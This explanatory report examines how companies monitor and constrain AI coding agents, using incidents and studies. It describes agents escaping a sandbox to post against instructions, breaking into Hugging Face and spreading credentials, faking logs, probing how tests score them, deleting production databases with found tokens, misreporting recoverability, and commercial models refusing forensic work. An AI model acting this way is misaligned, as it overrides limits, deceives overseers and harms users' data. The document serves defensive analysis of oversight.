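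METR has run tests of this kind, in which agents pursued a second task alongside their main one and another model had to detect this. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February states that the monitor's accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent. A measured catch rate may therefore no longer apply after a company upgrades its agents but not its monitor.

### OpenAI's long-running model

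When OpenAI began limited, monitored internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods, it found problems its tests had missed. In one case, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to open a pull request on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then opened the pull request.

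Earlier models had given up at this point, so tests designed around them were unlikely to reveal the problem. The action was discovered soon afterwards and OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but the result could not be made private again. Other contestants had already read the pull request, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

OpenAI paused access because of incidents like these. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs and made it easier for users to inspect sessions. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

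To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported on 20 July, several weeks later, that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

This is reasonable evidence that limited use can reveal failures that tests miss, but much weaker evidence about how well the monitor works. OpenAI did not publish the number of cases, the monitor's catch rate or its false-alarm rate. It also changed the model, tests and monitoring at the same time, so outsiders cannot tell how much the monitor contributed.

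The replays are hard to interpret too. OpenAI could not recreate every environment exactly, and the model did not necessarily attempt the same action again, so a replay may have gone well only because the model acted differently. The cases also came from the failures that had shaped the new safeguards, so success on them is weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle new kinds of failure.

The "low severity" rating partly reflects luck. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out before it took effect, but it might otherwise have lost somebody several hours of work.

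The user may also be the wrong person to decide when a paused session continues. They know the task best and can quickly recognise a false alarm, but they also want the work finished. For the most serious alerts, it seems better to involve someone who has no deadline to meet.

### An outside assessment of four companies

Most evidence about how well AI companies monitor their own agents comes from the companies themselves. One exception is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission), but not the means to make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June adds that the companies' monitoring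 had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

Readers can't judge what METR's published account leaves out. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information, and those that stayed could redact or anonymise non-public details. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also omitted some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

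### Eleven days from internet access to the final alert

The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which agents find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had removed some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In preliminary experiments afterwards, it found that its production harness and instructions could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside the task. The incident therefore can't show how often coding agents cause harm at an ordinary company, but it provides an unusually detailed record of when agents acted and when people noticed.

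| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of an internal server that supplies software packages | An alert fired on 27 June; on-call staff traced it to the evaluation and let it continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server | After another alert, OpenAI took the server offline and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet through the rebuilt server | OpenAI had restarted the evaluations on 7 July |
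| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 19 July | Took over more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert fired at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the runs by 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in |

OpenAI's monitoring had raised two alerts before the break-in. The first, on 27 June, came within a day of the takeover, and staff correctly identified the evaluation that caused it. They may have let the evaluation continue because agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, so signs of an attack are less alarming there than elsewhere. The second, on 5 July, led to repairs, but incident response leaders did not yet understand that agents were using the server to exchange messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI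 missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The alert on 19 July came eleven and a half days after the agents first reached the internet through the rebuilt server, and it concerned only activity inside OpenAI. Staff connected that activity to Hugging Face the next day, after they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company.

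Hugging Face had noticed sooner. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its software used a language model to sort through security telemetry, and several signals together exposed the intrusion. Hugging Face cut the agents off a little over two days after they first extracted data from its servers. Most of the attack happened over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

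These agents could do a lot in two days. They began sharing Hugging Face's credentials with each other within 26 minutes of first obtaining data from its servers. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters, so a daily review of logs would have been far too slow.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If such an alert had fired when the agents first extracted data, a pause an hour later would have come too late to keep the credentials from spreading. But the agents did not run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers until more than 11 hours after that first extraction, so the pause could still have prevented most of what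 followed.

This rule might have changed the decision on 27 June, since staff would have needed a reason to continue rather than to stop. It also makes false alarms disruptive. If a monitor produced 1,000 a month, responders would face more than 30 a day and would have half an hour to prove that each one was false. The rule is practical only if very few harmless runs trigger severe alerts.

OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in. In preliminary tests, a separate review of individual tool calls flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried. Both results are plausible, but OpenAI already knew what to look for, and it published no false-alarm rate for either check. Even after a timely page, somebody would still have had to stop the evaluation.

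Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding work rather than research runs like these. Its August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), says it paused one kind of training for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and extended monitoring to more of those systems.

### What investigators could reconstruct

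*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline, which reconstructs about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face matched its own platform logs with logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. It recovered those outside logs only while trying to stop the intrusion. Without them, it would have known much less about what the agents did before they reached its servers.

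Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the records in hours rather than the days it would usually have taken. It first tried commercial models, but they refused to process the attack commands because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

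METR's investigators, who included a researcher from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had over 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They established from these records that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack.

The reasoning also gave them better evidence of motive. Hugging Face had inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test scored their work, because many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. OpenAI, which also had the transcripts, still describes the agents as looking for solutions, so investigators can disagree about motive even when they have records of the agents' reasoning.

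METR's records were large but incomplete. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate when each action happened and check their method against 20 exact times. Many transcripts were also missing small parts of the run, and METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message channel.

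In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also faked some recorded output in small experiments. OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect the logs that its graders and monitors read, so the two accounts may concern different runs or different logs. In either case, a company should store its main record where agents can't change it.

The volume of evidence made the analysis less reliable. METR used about $400,000 worth of donated model access to analyse the transcripts with agents, mostly because people could not have read so many long transcripts in the time available. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR's staff took some time to catch these errors and expect that others remain.

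An ordinary engineering organisation would have far fewer sessions to investigate after an incident. But because Claude Code's telemetry leaves out the model's extended thinking, investigators would have to infer the agent's intent from its commands and messages, much as Hugging Face did.

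## Would these controls have prevented known production failures?

The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a hacking test. An ordinary company is more likely to lose a service or a database because an agent, or an engineer who relied on one, made a mistake during routine work. Four such failures between July 2025 and April 2026 are publicly documented in enough detail to compare with the controls. Amazon disputes how much AI had to do with two of them.

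### The AWS interruption of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, the AWS service that shows customers their cloud spending, stopped working in one region of mainland China. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times report that broke the story in February. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The agent had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and nobody else had to approve the change, although AWS normally requires a second person's approval.

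Amazon replied in a public statement that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the interruption brief and extremely limited, and said no customer had asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, but users can change which actions need it. Amazon didn't explain in its statement whether the engineer approved the deletion, or how staff noticed the fault and restored the service.

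Amazon and the Financial Times mainly disagree about what to call the cause. In its statement, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the Financial Times also reported the broad permissions. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The permissions would have allowed that, but this doesn't show that a person would have been as likely to choose deletion. Amazon also says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but gives no figures. A narrower role would have stopped the deletion whether Kiro or a person requested it.

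AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access and trained its staff. These measures seem compatible with the claim of user error, because peer review is a common remedy for human mistakes too, but The Decoder thinks they are hard to reconcile with that claim.

The Financial Times also reported a second AWS outage involving another of Amazon's AI coding tools. Amazon called this "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon, so the denial concerns which part of the company had the failure. Too little is public to assess the event further.

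### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. During the longest, which lasted almost six hours, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices. Amazon officially blamed a faulty software update, according to heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon*.

The dispute is about a briefing note for a meeting of retail engineers on 10 March. Futurism, quoting the Financial Times, reports that the note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". One contributing factor it listed was new uses of generative AI, for which safeguards "are not yet fully established". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the trend went back to the third quarter. Someone deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting, but the Financial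 Times saw both versions.

Amazon published a reply to this story as well:

| Question | Internal documents, as the press reported them | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| How many incidents involved AI? | A trend since the third quarter | One of the recent incidents |
| What part did AI play? | "Gen-AI assisted changes" | An engineer followed bad advice from an AI tool; no incident involved AI-written code |
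| Do AI-assisted changes now need senior approval? | Yes, if a junior or mid-level engineer makes them | No, Amazon introduced no new approval requirements |

Only the last row is a direct contradiction. Amazon's reply concerns outages within about a week, while the note described a longer period. "AI-assisted" is also broader than "AI-written", since it includes changes an engineer makes herself on an AI tool's advice. Amazon could therefore be right about that week even if the original note was right about the trend. The deletion doesn't show whether the reference was accurate, since the author may have removed it because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing. Amazon also says the Financial Times has corrected some of its first claims.

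In the incident that Amazon accepts was related to AI, the tool inferred its advice to an engineer from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon admits that its systems then allowed the engineer's mistake to have "broader impact than it should have". It says it has fixed the issue and updated its internal guidance, but doesn't describe the change the engineer made. Restricting what the tool could do would not have helped much, because the tool apparently needed only to read a wiki page and the engineer had the access to cause the damage.

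### Senior sign-off as a response

The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that, as a remedy, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies this, but other companies may well consider such a rule.

A senior engineer might have known that the wiki page was out of date. But the rule works only if somebody labels the change as AI-assisted, and an engineer who only asked a tool for advice may not think to label it. The rule also wouldn't cover an agent that deletes an environment directly, as Kiro reportedly did, because there may be no code change to review. A second person would have to approve the deletion itself.

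Senior engineers' time is limited too. If a department makes 600 AI-assisted changes a week and each takes 15 minutes to review, the reviews take 150 hours a week, which is full-time work for nearly four engineers. At four minutes each, the reviews would take 40 hours, but reviewers would probably miss a plausible mistake based on an old document.

Amazon also reportedly responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 of its most important retail systems, including ordering and payments. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes the reset as a way to add "controlled friction" to changes in those systems. Choosing which changes get extra controls by the system they affect seems better than choosing by the engineer's rank, since a broken checkout does the same harm whoever broke it. It also removes the need to know whether AI was involved.

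### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app as a 12-day experiment on Replit, a platform where an agent writes software that Replit also runs. The agent deleted his production database even though he had declared a code freeze.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually anyway. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

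NDTV (2025) reproduces posts by Lemkin and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. Lemkin accused the agent of hiding bugs with fake data and false reports. Two days later, Masad confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and wrote that this "should never be possible". The agent evidently had write access to the live database, and the code freeze was only an instruction.

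Replit began separating development from production databases automatically, improved its rollback system, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. In new apps, the agent's changes now go to the development database, and a developer has to move them into production, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

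PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. Crane, the company's founder, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

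The agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but the newest backup he could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from Crane's client firms, which no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as Crane confirmed in a 27 April post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

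Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, includes the same command and confirms that the agent used a token it had found on the user's machine. Each company has an interest in the other being blamed, so their agreement on these facts is fairly strong evidence. They disagree about other details about the token and about the backups.

Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. He claims that Railway offers no way to restrict a token. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens limited to one workspace or project, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. The Daily WTF questions why PocketOS was storing the token in its code.

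Crane believed that Railway kept its backups in the same volume as the data and that both had been lost. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still hadn't told Crane whether it could recover anything.

Railway already delayed deletions requested on its dashboard by 48 hours, but deletions requested through its API took effect immediately. It has since applied the same delay to API requests, which also protects engineers who make the same mistake with a script.

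### Comparing the failures with the controls

The table shows the effect each control would most likely have had (prevent, detect, limit or explain) if the company had already been using it. The retail row covers only the incident that Amazon accepts was related to AI.

| Failure | Logging | Standard workflow | Live monitoring | Narrower permissions | Tested backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Cost Explorer | Explain | Prevent, if it required a second approval | Prevent, if it checked commands before they ran | Prevent | Perhaps limit |
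| Amazon retail | Explain | Perhaps prevent | Little effect | Perhaps limit | Unclear |
| Replit | Explain | Prevent, if it used separate databases | Prevent, if it checked commands before they ran | Prevent | Limit |
| PocketOS | Explain | Perhaps prevent | Perhaps prevent | Prevent, if the agent couldn't reach a production token | Limit |

PocketOS already had written rules, so a template that only repeated them would probably have changed nothing. The rule that the agent later quoted prohibited destructive git commands but didn't mention databases. A hook that rejected any command containing "volumeDelete" would have stopped this request. But somebody would have had to think to block that command in advance, and the agent might have found another way to send it.

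PocketOS is a difficult case for monitoring too. The deletion request identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, which didn't show whether the data was live or a test copy. Agents also have good reasons to delete things in staging, so a monitor that paused every deletion would raise many false alarms. The agent's search through unrelated files for a token was a better warning. A monitor that followed the whole run as it happened could have paused the agent at that point, but a review even a minute after the deletion would have been too late.

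Railway's narrower tokens might not have prevented the deletion either. The ones Abdelwahab describes for a company's own scripts can be limited to one environment within a project, but apparently not to particular operations. A token for managing the production site's domains might therefore still have been able to delete the production database. PocketOS could have avoided this by running the agent in a sandbox that didn't contain the token, and Railway could have offered a token that could only change domains.

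A recent backup outside Railway would probably have reduced PocketOS's loss from three months of bookings to a day or less. A practice restore would also have shown Lemkin and Crane what they could recover. Lemkin's agent wrongly reported that he had no way to recover his data, and Crane didn't know about Railway's disaster copies.

PocketOS might not be able to count on the same help from Railway next time. A customer who had deleted data from inside a database asked for that help in a Railway forum thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A reply explained that the cases were very different, because PocketOS's agent had deleted the whole volume, and Railway keeps a snapshot when that happens.

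Whether backups would have helped AWS depends on why the interruption lasted 13 hours. If staff spent most of that time rebuilding the environment, a rehearsed rebuild might have shortened the interruption. The retail incident is even harder to judge without knowing what the engineer changed. A workflow that made the tool show the age of its sources might have warned the engineer. If the engineer was releasing new software, a canary release would probably have limited the damage better than anything in the table.

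### What logging would have added

Logging alone would not have prevented any of these failures. It also wasn't needed to detect them, because a missing database or a broken checkout is easy to notice.

Telemetry would have helped explain these failures, but only if it recorded enough detail. In a log that omitted the content of commands, the PocketOS deletion would have looked like any other successful command, because Railway carried out the request. Logging the full command would have explained much more, but it would also have stored a working key to the company's whole Railway account.

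Lemkin and Crane both asked their agents for an explanation. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. Cursor's agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane treats this as a confession, but a model writes such text afterwards, in reply to a question, and it may be no more reliable than the same agent's other reports. A transcript can confirm that Cursor's agent searched for a token and never checked which environment the volume belonged to, but neither a transcript nor an agent's own explanation can establish that Replit's agent "panicked".

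Records could have helped prevent the AWS failure if someone had reviewed them beforehand. A weekly list of agent sessions that used production roles might have revealed the overly broad role before December. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "entirely foreseeable", which suggests that some staff knew about the risk. But AWS could also have found the problem by reviewing each role's permissions, without records of what agents did.

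Better records could be more useful in the retail dispute. If Amazon labelled AI-assisted changes, it could compare their failure rate with that of other changes, and the dispute would no longer depend on why somebody edited a briefing note. Amazon may already have this information, but neither of its statements includes it.

### Why public incidents are a poor sample

These four cases are public because something large broke and somebody had a reason to talk about it. Silent failures, such as the altered invoice test, are rarely reported publicly. The four cases therefore probably make logging look less useful than it is, since it can help most when nobody would otherwise notice the failure or connect it with an agent.

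The public record also omits failures that a control prevented. Suppose agents at many companies attempt 1,000 destructive actions in a year. Permissions stop 900, monitors stop another 80 and backups let staff undo 15. The remaining five become news. Anyone who studied only those five would conclude that the controls had failed or been absent every time, even though they had stopped or helped undo 99.5% of the attempts. Similarly, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many of the actions its monitor blocked would have become incidents.

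Hindsight biases the table in the opposite direction, because it is easy to describe a restriction that would have prevented the database deletion once you know which token was used. Before the incident, PocketOS would have had to find that token among all its others and restrict it without blocking useful work.

The people and companies describing these incidents also have something at stake. Amazon sells Kiro, and the Financial Times' sources were anonymous. Crane had contacted lawyers before he published his account, and Railway's account also promotes its agent tools. Admissions that hurt the speaker deserve more weight. Masad admitted that an agent in development had deleted production data, and Railway admitted that its interface allowed immediate deletion.

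Repeated reports can make the evidence look stronger than it is when they rely on the same few people. The AI Incident Database, which collects published reports of harm involving AI, lists three reports on PocketOS and five on the Kiro case. One of those five, *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026), presents the agent's decision to delete the environment as fact, although the Financial Times had attributed it to anonymous sources and Amazon blamed the user.

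## Do organisations with these controls have fewer failures?

Four incidents can't show whether the controls make failures rarer in general. A comparison of many organisations with and without telemetry, shared templates and monitoring would be much more informative, but nobody seems to have published one. The closest studies measure how much engineers use AI, then look at failures, reverts or code quality.

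### What DORA's survey found

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, has surveyed software teams for more than a decade. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on answers from nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. Google sells AI coding tools and cloud platforms, so the report's unfavourable findings about either are probably more trustworthy than its favourable ones.

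In one of those findings, people who used AI more reported more of what DORA calls instability, which combines the change failure rate with the share of recent deployments that were unplanned fixes for bugs users had noticed. But they also reported higher throughput, meaning that their teams delivered changes faster and more often.

The year before, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% less throughput and 7.2% more instability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that he was not surprised to see throughput improve before stability does. This implies that stability will improve later, which the 2025 data can't test. In his review of the year, *DORA 2025*, Harvey (2025) wrote only that AI improves throughput but often reduces stability.

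The answers about failures are rough because respondents choose from bands that get wider as the rate rises, such as 4–8%, 8–16% and 16–32%. A team that cut its change failure rate from 15% to 9% would have given the same answer both times. The median answer was 8–16%, and 38% chose a higher band.

The survey also provides little evidence about coding agents, because 61% of respondents had never used AI in a mode where it works without direct oversight. DORA's score for AI adoption combines how much people rely on AI, how much they trust its output and how often they turn to it. It doesn't measure whether anyone logs or monitors what the AI does.

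### Better platforms, slightly more failures

The survey's closest equivalent to a shared workflow template is an internal platform, a set of common tools that many teams use to build, test and release software. DORA scored platforms on 12 characteristics, such as whether they automate tasks, give clear feedback and help people follow required processes. Respondents with higher-scoring platforms reported better products and organisational performance, but also slightly more instability.

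One explanation, which DORA suggests but didn't test, is that a good platform makes failures easy to undo, so teams experiment more and accept more small failures. This is plausible, and it would mean that the extra failures do little harm. But DORA did test a similar argument about AI, that faster delivery makes instability less damaging, and found no evidence for it. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout.

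Platforms did matter for what organisations got out of AI. Where the platform was poor, AI adoption had almost no relationship with organisational performance, and where it was good, the relationship was strong. DORA found similar patterns for six other conditions:

- a clear policy on AI
- good internal data
- AI tools that can reach that data
- frequent commits and use of rollbacks
- small changes
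- a focus on users

DORA's model links these seven conditions to seven outcomes, including code quality and throughput, but not to instability. Teams that often used rollbacks got more out of AI, but DORA says that relying on rollbacks doesn't directly reduce instability. The report is a reasonable basis for investing in shared tools, but it doesn't show that they would reduce failures.

### Why the survey can't establish cause

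Suppose a company has 50 teams working on new products, where 12% of changes fail, and 50 teams maintaining old ones, where 4% fail. Logging has no effect on failures in either group, but 40 of the new-product teams use it and only 10 of the maintenance teams do. The average failure rate is then 10.4% for teams with logging and 5.6% for teams without it. A survey of these teams would wrongly suggest that logging increases failures.

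DORA tries to avoid this problem by comparing people with similar traits, environments and processes, but it can only adjust for what it measured. Causation could also run the other way, if companies build better platforms because their releases keep failing. Teams with better platforms may also notice more of their failures.

DORA's adoption score includes trust in AI. An engineer whose AI-written code has just caused an outage will probably trust AI less, which lowers her score. The true association between AI use and instability could therefore be stronger than the one DORA found.

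DORA acknowledges the general problem in a note saying that it now describes comparisons rather than effects. However, its executive summary still says that AI adoption "improves" throughput and "increases" instability.

### A company that doubled its output

Company records avoid some of these problems. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of the new pull requests as AI-authored.

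To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after she started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same (a method called difference-in-differences). Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. The rest of the increase came from company-wide trends.

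Review could not keep up. The number of pull requests across the company rose 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share that the company merged slipped from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

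This study of AI use can't show whether the company's controls worked. The policies on training, budgets and review applied to every developer, so there was no comparison group. He et al. point out that estimating the effect of such policies would require studying several companies.

The study does, however, offer some evidence that telemetry can miss AI use. According to the usage logs for the two main tools, 113 developers never adopted AI, but 36 of them, almost a third, had opened at least one pull request that the company had labelled AI-authored.

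### What a flat revert rate can show

The flat revert rate is somewhat encouraging, because it should have risen if AI had made a typical change much worse and engineers had noticed and reverted the bad ones. The company's median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so there were fewer reverts per line of new code.

But a rate can stay flat while the number of failures doubles. A team that merges 1,000 changes a month and reverts 2% of them has 20 reverts a month. If its output rises to 2.09 times that level and the rate stays the same, it has about 42. Customers and on-call engineers have to deal with all 42, however many other changes went well. At the company, the share of changes that were reverted fell as developers used more AI, but the number of reverts per developer still rose by about 40%.

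Revert counts also exclude faults that engineers fix in a new change. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. The fixes may have addressed faults in new AI-written code or cleared a backlog of old bugs. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no access to the company's issue tracker.

They tried an indirect test instead. In the week after an AI-authored pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests that authors were busier in general. The test doesn't count fixes by colleagues or in other repositories, and even its longer version covered only 14 days. It could easily have missed the invoice error from the altered test, which customers noticed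 after two weeks.

AI-authored pull requests were 6.7 points less likely than others to be reverts. Reverts seldom carried the AI label, probably because undoing a change takes one click and no AI. The result therefore doesn't show that engineers reverted AI-written code less often.

He and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out slower or less visible harm. Their interpretation seems right. A company could learn more by counting outages and customer-reported bugs per month as well as reverts per change.

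### Code quality in open-source projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, used difference-in-differences to examine open-source projects that adopted the code editor Cursor. It found that Cursor sped up development in the short term and made the code more complex in the long term.

The study also counted warnings from SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely problems. After projects adopted Cursor, their average number of new warnings about complex code rose from 7.59 to 22.92 a month. Monthly warnings about naming rose by 21.32, and those about untidiness, such as unused variables and commented-out code, rose by 16.15.

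These counts have the opposite weakness to a revert rate. A project that writes three times as much code will get about three times as many warnings even if its quality stays the same. This breakdown also compares projects only with their own past, so the results include the effects of anything else that changed. A warning about a badly named variable isn't evidence of a failure, although complicated code is harder to repair when something does fail. The study recommends that quality checks grow with output, but it didn't test whether projects with more checks did better.

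Human review has also declined beyond the one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. In a typical quarter, the share of pull requests reviewed by another person was 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written ones than for the rest. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so it may come from a few prolific people who rarely wait for review, whatever tools they use.

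| Study | What it compares | What it counts | Does it measure the controls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | People who use AI more or less, and better or worse platforms | Failures that respondents report | Only platforms, which are a distant relative of templates |
| He and colleagues | Developers before and after they adopt AI | Pull requests, reverts, fixes and reviews | No |
| *Speed at the Cost of Quality* | Projects before and after they adopt Cursor | Speed, complexity and warnings | No |
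| *Comprehension Audits* | AI-written and other pull requests | Human reviews and comments | No |

### More approval did not mean fewer failures

After an incident, companies often require somebody outside the team, such as a manager or a change advisory board, to approve changes before release. In DORA's early surveys, which Forsgren, Humble and Kim summarised in their 2018 book *Accelerate*, teams that needed outside approval delivered more slowly and did not have fewer failed changes. DORA looked again in 2019 and still found no sign that formal approval went with fewer failures.

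These are survey associations too, so outside approval could still have a real benefit. If companies demand approval mainly for their most fragile systems, those systems might fail even more often without it. But approval might not help, because a board that sees a one-page summary of a change is unlikely to spot a fault that the team's own tests and reviewers missed.

Later findings are compatible with this. In the 2025 survey, nearly 40% of respondents belonged to groups that were both fast and stable, so stability doesn't require a slow process. Another 17% were in a group DORA calls "constrained by process", with stable systems but inefficient procedures, little impact and a lot of burnout. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with a human review fell by 21 percentage points and the share of reverts didn't rise. But automated review expanded at the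 same time and may have caught problems that people no longer looked for.

The evidence suggests that a company shouldn't expect much from sending every AI-assisted change to somebody outside the team. It isn't a good argument against asking a second person before an agent deletes a production environment, because that person has one clear question to answer about a command that should be rare.

### The missing study

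A large company could find out whether the controls work by introducing them in stages. It could, for example, randomly divide its teams into four groups and give the controls to one more group every two months. Halfway through, half of the teams would have the controls, and the company could compare their failure rate with that of the other teams over the same weeks.

The random order matters because volunteers differ from their colleagues. At the company with the doubling target, early adopters of AI were already far more productive than their colleagues before they started using it. If the most careful teams volunteered for monitoring first, they would probably have fewer failures even if the monitoring did nothing.

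The main difficulty is size. To compare two failure rates p₁ and p₂, each arm of the study (the teams with the controls, and the teams without them) needs about this many changes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a fall from 5% to 4%:

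n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0384) / 0.0001 ≈ 6,700

This assumes the changes are independent, but changes from one team share the same code, habits and tests. The intra-team correlation ρ measures how alike changes from the same team are. If each team contributes m changes, the company has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 100 changes from each team and a correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98, so each arm needs about 20,000 changes.

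| Fall in the change failure rate | Changes per arm if independent | Changes per arm with 100 per team | Teams per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 4% | 6,700 | 20,000 | 200 |
| 10% to 8% | 3,200 | 9,600 | 96 |
| 5% to 2.5% | 900 | 2,700 | 27 |

Few companies have 400 teams, and running the study for longer doesn't help much. Even with 1,000 changes from each team, the study would need about 140 teams per arm to detect a fall from 5% to 4%. A company with 60 teams could detect a halving of the rate, so the study is worth running there only if the company thinks the controls might have an effect that large. Several companies could also agree on a common design and pool their results.

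The table applies to two groups that run side by side for the whole study. A staged rollout may need fewer teams, because each team can also be compared with its own record from before it had the controls. The reduction depends on the rollout schedule and on how much a team's failure rate changes from month to month, so the company should simulate its plan before starting.

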